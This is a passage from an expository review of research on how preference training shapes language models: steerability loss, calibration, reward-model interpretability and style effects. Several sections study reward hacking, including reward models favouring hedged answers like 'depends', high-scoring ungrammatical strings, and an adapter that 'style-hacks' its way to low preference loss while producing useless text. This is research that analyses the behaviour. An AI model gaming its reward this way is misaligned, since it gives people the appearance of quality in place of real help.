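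The post-trained version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what feedback training teaches. On eight tests of general ability, where examples only remind the model what to do, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the post-trained models could still learn a task format from examples, but had more trouble learning about a person or an unfamiliar distribution.

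Post-training hurt the models' probabilities much more than their best guesses. On the World Values Survey, with up to 21 of a person's earlier answers in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's real answers, which is what the reported loss measures, fell from 22% to under 2%, because the post-trained model was far too confident when it was wrong. Llama's mean fell less, from about 21% to 17%.

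For a user who wants one reply, a loss of 2 points in accuracy hardly matters. Overconfidence matters more when a system has to offer several plausible drafts or detect that it has too little information about the user's preferences. The comparison also can't show that human feedback caused the decline, since post-training usually includes imitation and other training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for a few examples to shift, or may concentrate too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, but they leave the question open.

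Their remedy, *Spectrum Tuning*, starts again from the pretrained model. Each training sequence contains a description, then many examples from one source in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs, and it trains on the data once. For the first output it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits, then adjusting to the examples as they accumulate. One time in five, the training leaves out the description, so the model has to rely on the examples alone.

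On tasks from sources kept out of training, models tuned with Spectrum Tuning gave better probabilities than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. Spectrum Tuning therefore preserves and slightly improves an ability the pretrained models already had. But the tuned models learned to fit distributions, not to hold a conversation, so the result doesn't show whether a helpful assistant can also keep this ability.

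### Training on one side of a disagreement

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause, so Dierking and colleagues trained their own models and changed only a few things at a time. They distinguish a model's *default*, the view it expresses when nobody specifies one, from its *steerability*, how well it follows instructions to take another view. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default does no harm as long as it stops when the user says they are vegan. *Default collapse* means that one view comes to dominate when the prompt is neutral, while *steerability loss* means that instructions to take another view work less well.

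Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference:

| Dimension | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to hierarchy |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Stay flexible | Plan for predictability |
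| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Time orientation | Honour present and past commitments | Work towards future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment | Enjoy life freely |

One of the dilemmas is about travel, and the choice is between a detailed schedule and a flexible one. For each dimension, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each side, making twelve copies. They left a third of the questions on most topics, and every question about work or family, out of training to see whether the effects would spread to them.

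The study trained all three models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates the chosen side's answer and no preferences are involved. It also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, and Llama-3.1 with RLHF, where the reward model had learned to favour one side.

The SFT results for Llama-3.1 are the most dramatic. The first three rows show shares of multiple-choice questions. For the last two, the model answered in its own words, and another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated its position from 1 to 7.

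| Average over twelve copies | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written default (7 is fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Written answer under instruction (7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

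The starting defaults are balanced because each question counts once towards each side. Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 training steps, about a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, which the models had never seen in training, so the copies had learned to favour a value in general rather than just memorising answers.

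### What the preference methods did

The DPO penalty weight had a large effect on steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default became almost completely one-sided at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with a weight of 2 and fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still take the other side on request.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1 picked the trained side by default on 52% of questions at a KL penalty weight of 0.2, and on 90% at 0.02. In the multiple-choice test, steerability declined at every weight, and faster when the penalty was weaker. This is what we would expect if pressure towards one side reduces steerability.

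The written answers don't fit that pattern. Steerability, averaged over instructions to take either side, fell furthest where the penalty was fairly strong, ending at 4.31 with a KL weight of 0.1 compared with 5.38 at 0.001. Yet at 0.1 the default had barely moved, reaching only 57%. The judge also marked about three in ten of that model's written answers as malformed. These copies had trained only on a few hundred two-option questions, so some of the loss may be general damage from narrow training and have little to do with favouring one side. The multiple-choice test is also weak here, because it compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, and the RLHF models often put less than half of their probability on those two letters combined.

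Real annotators rarely all agree, so Dierking and colleagues also reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions. Under the weakest penalty, the default collapsed about as far as it had with unanimous labels, to 93% compared with 92%. The reward model had learned to favour the majority's side on most questions, and a weak penalty then enlarged that majority, as it does with any shared reward model. When the labels split 55 to 45, the default collapsed to 70%.

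### Has the model forgotten the other side?

A model could fail to take the opposing view because it can no longer identify what that view implies, or because it can but still gives the trained answer. To distinguish these causes, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model only which of two answers expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this recognition test. They conclude that outright refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share of the failures.

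The written answers suggest that the models had forgotten less than this implies. Near the end of SFT, the Llama copies picked the trained side's option on almost every question, whichever side the prompt requested. But when the researchers removed the options and asked for the opposing view in prose, the answers leaned towards that view, scoring 4.89 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. A model that can argue for a view can presumably still identify what it implies, so the models may just have learned to choose the trained side whenever they see two options.

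The instruction moved the written answers further after training than before. On a scale where 7 is the opposing side, the original model went from 4.00 to 6.28 when told to take that side, a shift of 2.28. The final copies went from 1.91 to 5.12, a shift of 3.21. They still ended up further from the opposing side than the original model because they started much further from it. A user who asked for the opposing view would get a weaker version of it, but that loss is much milder than a fall from 88% to 0.9%.

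Recognition training restored most of what the copies had lost. The researchers trained the final SFT copies only on questions about which answer fits which description, for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability were both above 90%, and most defaults from the earlier training remained. But the copy trained towards present and past commitments kept its default on only 35% of questions, and one of the copies trained on achievement wrote valid answers just 21% of the time. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition prompts are worded much like the steering prompts, so the gain may partly reflect practice on a similar task.

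Their second dataset casts some doubt on the link between recognition and steering. It contains real survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before any further training, Llama-3.1 already gave the liberal answer to 82% of the political questions and was steerable on only 46%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If losing recognition were the main cause of the drop in steerability, recognition should have fallen too. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

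These experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but not how much damage there is in the models people use. Developers of deployed models combine many goals and train on varied instructions, whereas these copies were trained on one kind of question in one direction. All the training before the remedy used multiple-choice questions, and the written tests showed milder effects. Each configuration ran only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs. Dierking and colleagues say they don't mean to characterise deployed models.

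### Fixing how often each view appears

Weakening the training would keep more views available, but it would also give up some of the improvements the training was for. Dierking and colleagues propose keeping the usual objective and adding a target for how often each view should appear. Let $p_\pi$ be the shares of the policy's responses that express each view, and let $q$ be the shares the developer wants. With $\beta$ as the KL weight and $\gamma$ as the weight on the new target, training maximises

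$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q).$$

For a single prompt, they prove that the best policy gives view $s$ a share

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma},$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the share that ordinary training would have produced. Within each view, the relative probabilities of the responses stay exactly as ordinary training would leave them. The policy still favours a well-written defence of a view over a poor one, and only the balance between views changes.

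In the mortgage example, ordinary training with $\beta=0.1$ produced the technical answer 95% of the time. If the developer treats the two answers as two views and wants an even split, that share falls to about 82% with $\gamma=0.1$ and about 57% with $\gamma=0.9$. As $\beta$ approached zero, the plain answer would disappear under ordinary training but would keep a share of about 42% with $\gamma$ held at 0.9.

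The practical version, *stance-distribution matching*, uses one language model to identify which prompts involve a given disagreement and another to rate the position each response takes. It compares the target with the ratings pooled over all relevant prompts, because estimating the share of responses taking each position separately for each prompt would require too many samples. A policy could therefore meet the target while being completely one-sided on every question, if it favoured different sides on different questions.

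In two trial runs, answers moved closer to a target on one dimension after training with a reward model that favoured one side of another dimension. In the first run, the default probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The same language model judged the answers during and after training, so the improvement might be smaller with a different judge.

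This method can stop a view from disappearing but, like the other ways of improving a compromise, it doesn't personalise the text. It has not yet been tested to see whether it also keeps a model responsive to instructions, and Dierking and colleagues list that test among the next steps.

### Missing the target and moving sideways

A two-option test records only whether the model picked the right option. Requests about style need a finer measure that also detects side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) represents each text as a point whose coordinates, each between 0 and 1, measure reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. A program can calculate all four.

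Suppose a user asks for a text that is harder to read and says nothing about formality. The original has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. There are three things to measure:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error: distance from the output to the target | $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}$ | 0.32 |
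| Miscalibration: over- or undershoot, as a share of the change requested | $0.1/0.4$ | 0.25 |
| Orthogonality: sideways movement, as a share of the distance moved | $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}$ | 0.71 |

The text moved three-quarters of the way to the requested reading difficulty, but it changed just as much in ways the user hadn't asked for, including becoming much more formal.

A text can become harder to read without becoming more formal, because the reading-difficulty score depends on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word, and the formality score on the mix of parts of speech. On Chang and colleagues' scale, a change of 0.4 in difficulty is about four US school grades. A writer could make nearly all of that change by adding an average of ten words to each sentence, without changing the kinds of words used. But models tend to change both attributes together. When asked only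 for a harder text, Llama-3.3-70B usually made it more formal too.

The main test had 2,048 rewriting requests, each asking for changes to three of the four attributes. The median steering error was 0.45 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.43 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.77 for picking a point at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Within the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.67 at 8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 70 billion. Sideways movement hardly improved, and the best model's median for it was 0.72, about the same as in the worked example.

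That figure somewhat exaggerates the side effects. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality, and the model changes only the difficulty, orthogonality is again 0.71, even though nothing the user wanted left alone has changed. When a user requests three changes at once, getting their proportions wrong counts as sideways movement. Comparing requests that follow the usual pattern with requests that go against it gives cleaner evidence. Llama-3.3-70B's median error was 0.40 when difficulty and formality were both supposed to rise or both to fall, and 0.54 when one was supposed to rise and the other to fall. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model showed similar gaps.

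The newest models in the study, including GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, came out in 2025, and later ones may do better. All of them had already been through post-training, and the study didn't compare them with their pretrained versions. The results therefore show what instructions still fail to control, but not whether feedback training made the models easier or harder to steer.

Better prompts solved only part of the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific editing advice and dropping an order to leave everything else alone cut miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44, but side effects remained severe. Chang and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning, with the distance from the target as the penalty. They used only difficulty and formality, and requested a change in one at a time. No person judged anything, so this is a test of what a precise reward can do, and not of human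 feedback. The figures are averages on new texts:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Trained on the full distance | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Trained only to avoid sideways movement | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

Training on the full distance made the model much better at reaching the requested level, but it didn't reduce side effects. The low starting figure for orthogonality is misleading because the untrained model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. After training, the model no longer returned texts unchanged.

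The trained model also appeared to control the two attributes more independently. Before training, orthogonality was 0.22 for requests that followed the usual pattern and 0.33 for requests that went against it. Afterwards, both were about 0.32. Chang and colleagues see this as progress, but nearly all of the narrowing came from worse results on the easier requests, those that followed the usual pattern.

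A reward can produce side effects, as one rewrite shows. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model filled it with adverbs and interjections and described a man as "totally getting roasted". These changes lowered the formality score, which counts parts of speech, but also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. By the readability formula, the text became nearly three school grades harder to read. A person might have found it easier, but a rule-based score can't measure that.

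### Which instructions gain and which lose

Most of these results can be explained if training strengthens the effect of an instruction when the rewarded answer depends on that instruction, and weakens it when the same kind of answer is rewarded whatever the prompt says. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to tens of thousands of different requests, and a response that ignored the request would usually have ranked low. In the one-sided experiments, no training prompt asked for the other side, so training never rewarded the model for responding to such a request. Recognition training, Spectrum Tuning and training on varied style targets all made the right output depend on the prompt again, and each improved some form of steering. A direct test would repeat the one-sided training with instructions to take either view mixed in, and check whether the default still shifts while the model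 remains steerable.

If this is right, feedback training should help most with instructions that people often give and annotators can easily check, such as those about task, format and limits. The evidence for that gain is strong. Feedback training is more likely to make models worse at following requests to depart from a favoured viewpoint, though the clearest evidence comes from artificially narrow training. Post-trained models also seem worse at adapting to a person through examples, mainly because they are overconfident, but human feedback may not be the part of post-training responsible. Models struggle with unusual combinations of style, but we don't know whether feedback made them worse at this.

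People with common preferences therefore have the most to gain. The model's default behaviour suits people with unusual tastes less well, so they depend more on prompts to correct it, and prompts are least reliable for the kinds of change they are likely to want.

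## Can people read what the feedback taught the model?

Users can correct a model's habits with a prompt only if they know what those habits are, and developers who want to remove a habit at its source need to know which judgements produced it. Both are hard to work out. In the PRISM example, the participant could have preferred the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma one for its accuracy, caution or length. Researchers have looked for the reasons in the dataset, the reward model and the policy.

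### Naming what people chose

One choice can't separate the possible reasons, but thousands of choices can if the differences between responses vary enough. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find recurring differences without deciding in advance what to look for. They turn each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder* then rewrites this difference $d$ as a short list of active features $f$ and rebuilds the difference from them:

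$$f = S(W_e d + b_e), \qquad \hat d = W_d f + b_d.$$

The function $S$ keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training brings $\hat d$ as close to $d$ as possible, so the network has to learn differences that recur often. Movva and colleagues allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

The features come without names, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and proposes a name, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model, given only the name, then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs has more of that quality. If its judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's real values, Movva and colleagues discard the feature. They then fit a logistic regression that estimates how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

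The readable features predict choices fairly well. Their average AUC was 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.766. The features therefore keep about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Most of the loss comes from using ready-made embeddings, since the few active features keep 84% of what the full embeddings can predict.

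Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response. A language model matched the annotator's explanation to at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The features are therefore related to the reasons people give, though people's accounts of their own choices are not always accurate.

A developer might not want several of these preferences. LMArena, in the table, is the current name of Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is an early dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

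| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8% | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
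| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% | 12% |

LMArena's users often voted for toxic content over a refusal, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals to harmful help. Many developers combine the two datasets and so train on contradictory labels. PRISM's participants may have wanted a model to discuss an issue without taking a firm side, which would explain why the two PRISM rows also look contradictory. Reading only one of those rows would give the wrong idea.

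The features also show what a dataset can measure. PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, whereas Community Alignment's differ in topic and values but are fairly consistent in style. This supports the earlier suspicion that a lack of stylistic variety helped to hide individual tastes in Community Alignment.

Movva and colleagues then relabelled the LMArena pairs in which the anti-refusal preference had favoured harmful responses. Safety on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. This is good evidence that the original labels had made the reward model worse at judging safety, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. Voters may have objected to being lectured, in which case a polite refusal would have done better than a preachy one.

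The same features can describe individuals. Movva and colleagues fitted personal weights on selected subjective features for annotators in Community Alignment, and report that this improved held-out predictions with only a few examples from each person. Eldagla and colleagues had found no gain from fitting to individuals on this dataset. The results may differ because a handful of weights takes less data to estimate than an adjustment to a reward model's whole internal representation. Testing each annotator's weights on other annotators would show how much of the improvement is specific to the individual.

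### Choices compressed into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ask a language model for the reasons directly. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from the judgements. They look for the constitution $c$, with at most $n$ principles, that best allows a language model to reproduce people's choices:

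$$\max_{|c|\le n}\ \text{agreement}\big(\text{people's choices},\ \text{model's choices given } c\big).$$

A language model reads each pair of responses and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The system groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The system discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or are wrong more often than right, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

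They tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. With the real labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, because its own preferences already matched people's. They therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o alone then agreed with 27% of the labels. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs, so the principles gave the model information it would not have supplied itself. But reversing GPT-4o's own answers would have matched about 73% of the labels, more than the constitution achieved.

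To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues tested selected principles on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. On PRISM, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and predicted the choice correctly in 57.7% of them. Favouring numbered lists was right 71.6% of the time but applied to only 18% of pairs. The preference for lists is stronger where it applies, but length predicts more choices overall. If we guess wherever a principle doesn't apply, the length principle predicts 57.5% of all choices and the list principle 53.8%.

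Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that none of them proves what an annotator was thinking. The problem is worst for individuals. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users who had made only 9 and 12 choices, and tested each constitution on the same choices used to produce it. A rule that picks at random matches at least eight of nine choices about 2% of the time, so about two in 100 candidate rules would fit that well by luck. The personal constitutions did not transfer to the other user, but we would expect the same of rules that fitted by luck.

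### Asking people to correct the explanation

The person who made the choices can sometimes check what the system inferred from them. With *PLUS*, users can read and correct a summary of those inferences. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether such corrections improve predictions.

A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. For films, one dimension runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional". The language model compares options on each dimension, and a linear regression finds the direction in embedding space that best matches the results. A person's reward is then a weighted sum of these named dimensions. After each choice, the system shows the person what it would infer from that choice, and they can confirm, remove or change each inference. The final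 weights $\theta$ minimise

$$L_{\text{choices}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar\theta$ represents the corrections. A larger $\mu$ gives what the person says more influence relative to what they chose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than random directions did, and people's corrections improved accuracy further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles in direct comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than accuracy because people may like a profile that flatters them.

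These experiments didn't include chatbot responses, which seem harder to describe. In the other domains, including wine, the dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation between options, roughly half of what the best possible set of the same size could capture. For chatbot responses, 15 dimensions captured 6%, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 could capture. Those dimensions might still include the differences that matter to people, but they don't describe most of the ways two responses can differ.

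### Scores with labels

A reward model can be readable by design. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), gives a response separate scores $s_k$ for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, which it learns from human or AI ratings. A *gating network* reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count:

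$$r(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,s_k(x,y).$$

Suppose the Zuma answer scores 0.1 for correctness and 0.2 for caution, and the Ramaphosa answer scores 0.9 and 0.8. If the gating network gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and caution 0.2, the Ramaphosa answer wins by 0.76, of which correctness supplies 0.64. If the weights are swapped, it wins by 0.64, of which caution supplies 0.48. The choice is the same, but the reader can now see which attribute contributed most. The reader still can't see why the answer scored 0.9 for correctness, because the network behind each attribute score is as opaque as before.

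Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to get around this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. To build their reward model, *SARM*, they first trained the autoencoder on a Llama-3 model's middle-layer activations on ordinary text. They then removed the later layers and learned one weight for each feature from preference pairs. The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight, so the arithmetic behind any score is fully visible.

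GPT-4o named the features after reading passages that activated them. One with a positive weight is about calculation and programming, and one with a negative weight is about harmful advice. The names are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o labelled another positively weighted feature as ethics and privacy, but one of its three published examples is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If the feature responds to polite sign-offs as well as to ethics, the reward model may be rewarding politeness through a feature labelled as ethics. Similarly, Eldagla and colleagues found that the direction for "repetition" in a reward model depended on which language model had written the examples.

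To test whether the features control the score, the researchers chose the one most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. The intervention worked for this one feature, but it changed the reward model rather than the text, so it can't confirm that the feature means what its name suggests. Confirming that would require making a response safer without changing anything else, then checking that this feature, and few others, changed.

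*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ready-made autoencoders and leaves the language model unchanged. It counts how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, then picks the 128 features most strongly associated with each kind. A small network scores a response from its position along the directions of these 256 features. The method trains less than 1% as many parameters as a conventional reward model.

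### What readability costs

On the three datasets used to test SparseRM, which concern safety and truthfulness, readability cost almost no accuracy:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the model's activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

But random directions, which have no meaning, came within 3 points of the selected ones. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the reasons for the score. The small network also combines its 256 inputs non-linearly, so a feature has no single weight that a person could read.

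Policies trained on data filtered by SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained with the full activations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to features that generalise better to new text. The gap was largest on SafeRLHF, but with about 1,000 test pairs, the standard error there is about 1.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

SARM's results look more impressive, but it wasn't compared with a conventional reward model of the same size, so we can't tell whether a less readable version would have scored higher. Its 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above GPT-4.1 at 72.3, the 7.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model at 71.8 and ArmoRM at 66.5. SARM's two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the largest version's score to 68.4, so the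 trained features do help.

An interpretable reward model may also seem to lose little performance because its explanations are long. Movva and colleagues describe a pair of responses with about four features and lose a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. SARM's settings imply that up to 192 of 65,536 features contribute to each score when it uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A person can check any one of these features, but nobody could keep track of all 192 and explain why a response won. Keeping only the ten largest contributions and measuring how often the winner changes would give a fairer idea of how much performance is lost when the explanation is short enough to follow.

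### Scoring every word

Another approach examines what a reward model scores highly, without using named features. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

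The rankings differed even between two models from the same developer. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the other ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" highly. The first model's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had ranked thousands of things, people and concepts by choosing between pairs. Human and model rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs, while two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. People placed "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely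 to explain so large a gap. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mostly in harmful, rejected responses in the training data, so the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves, but developers document their data too poorly for anyone to confirm this.

Some answers scored well whatever the question. "Depends" did well both when the researchers asked for the best thing ever and when they asked for the worst. A reward model that gives high scores to non-committal answers would explain habits like InstructGPT's hedging, though Christian and colleagues didn't test InstructGPT's reward model.

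Some of the preferences in the rankings seem to come from the text-prediction model that each reward model started as, rather than from feedback. Reward models built on the same language model resembled each other even after allowing for their benchmark ranks. Many gave higher scores to more common words, even after Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive the words were. To separate inherited preferences from those learned from feedback, researchers could train reward models from different starting models on the same preference pairs and keep only the preferences that all of them learn.

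The method covers every possible one-word answer, but people rarely want those. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The highest-scoring strings it found were mostly ungrammatical and full of emojis, asterisks and cheerful phrases. A trained policy is unlikely to write them, because the model it started from assigns them almost no probability.

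### From the reward to the text

The same point applies to ordinary text. For two responses to one prompt, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

In the one-user case, the starting model contributed −1.39 to the log-odds of the fuller answer and the reward contributed +1.10. The total is −0.29, which gives the fuller answer a 43% chance. The reward explains only the smaller of the two contributions.

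When the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, the reward has more influence on the policy, but it still can't explain why the policy produced a particular text. Thousands of answers may have almost the same reward, and which one the policy produces depends on the starting model and on chance. The reward also scores the response as a whole, so it can't explain individual sentences. To explain the text, researchers have to study the policy itself.

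In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) look for traces of the feedback inside a trained policy. They rewrite its activations as sparse features and fit a *probe*, a small model that estimates from those features what feedback a text would have received. They then compare the estimates with the true feedback to measure how accurately the policy has learned it. But a probe can find information that the policy never uses, so an accurate estimate does not explain what the policy writes.

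### How much of the improvement is style?

A more direct way is to let training change only features that people can name. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small *adapter* that adjusts sparse features at one layer. At each token, the adapter reads the activations $h$ and computes

$$a = W h + b, \qquad v_i = \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\max(|a_i|-\tau_i,\,0).$$

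A positive $v_i$ strengthens feature $i$ and a negative one weakens it, but the feature doesn't change if $a_i$ is smaller than the threshold $\tau_i$. The autoencoder's decoder converts these changes back into activations, and the model continues generating text. The list of adjusted features therefore contains everything the model learned from the training. This list averaged 95 entries per token for the 2-billion-parameter model and 58 for the 9-billion-parameter one.

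The adapter learned from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated feedback. The preference labels came from ArmoRM, not from people. The training method was SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no KL penalty.

A language model sorted the features into style, such as lists and punctuation, and alignment, such as ethics and honesty. Ferrao and colleagues then cancelled the adapter's changes to each group and measured how much worse the preference loss became. They also trained new adapters that could not use style features at all. Lower figures are better:

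| Preference loss | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| After training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Trained adapter without its alignment changes | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Trained adapter without its style changes | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, cancelling the style changes undid 58% of the improvement, and cancelling the alignment changes undid 1%. In the larger model the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues call this *style-hacking* and conclude that control over style is causally necessary for a high reward. The last row of the table contradicts that for the larger model, since an adapter with no access to style features still achieved 96% of the improvement. Training used style features when they were available, but the model could improve nearly as much without them.

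The labels are uncertain too. The language model's sorting agreed only moderately with people's. Some of the features that the larger model's adapter strengthened most were named for French computer terms, medical statistics and software licences. It is hard to see how these would improve an answer to an ordinary question, so either the names are wrong or the adapter was using the features in a way the names don't describe.

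The generated text got much worse. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a language model as judge, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero. Conventional SimPO training left the same model's mathematics score at 78%. The two methods reached a similar preference loss in very different ways, so it is doubtful that the adapter shows what ordinary training does. Adapters without style features produced slightly better text, with a win rate of 5.6%, still far below the untrained model's.

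The experiment does show that a model can have a low preference loss and still write almost useless text. It is also a reason to check style first when a reward looks suspiciously high. Findeis and colleagues and Movva and colleagues found that people's own choices also favoured lists and formatting, so ArmoRM is not the only source of this preference.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

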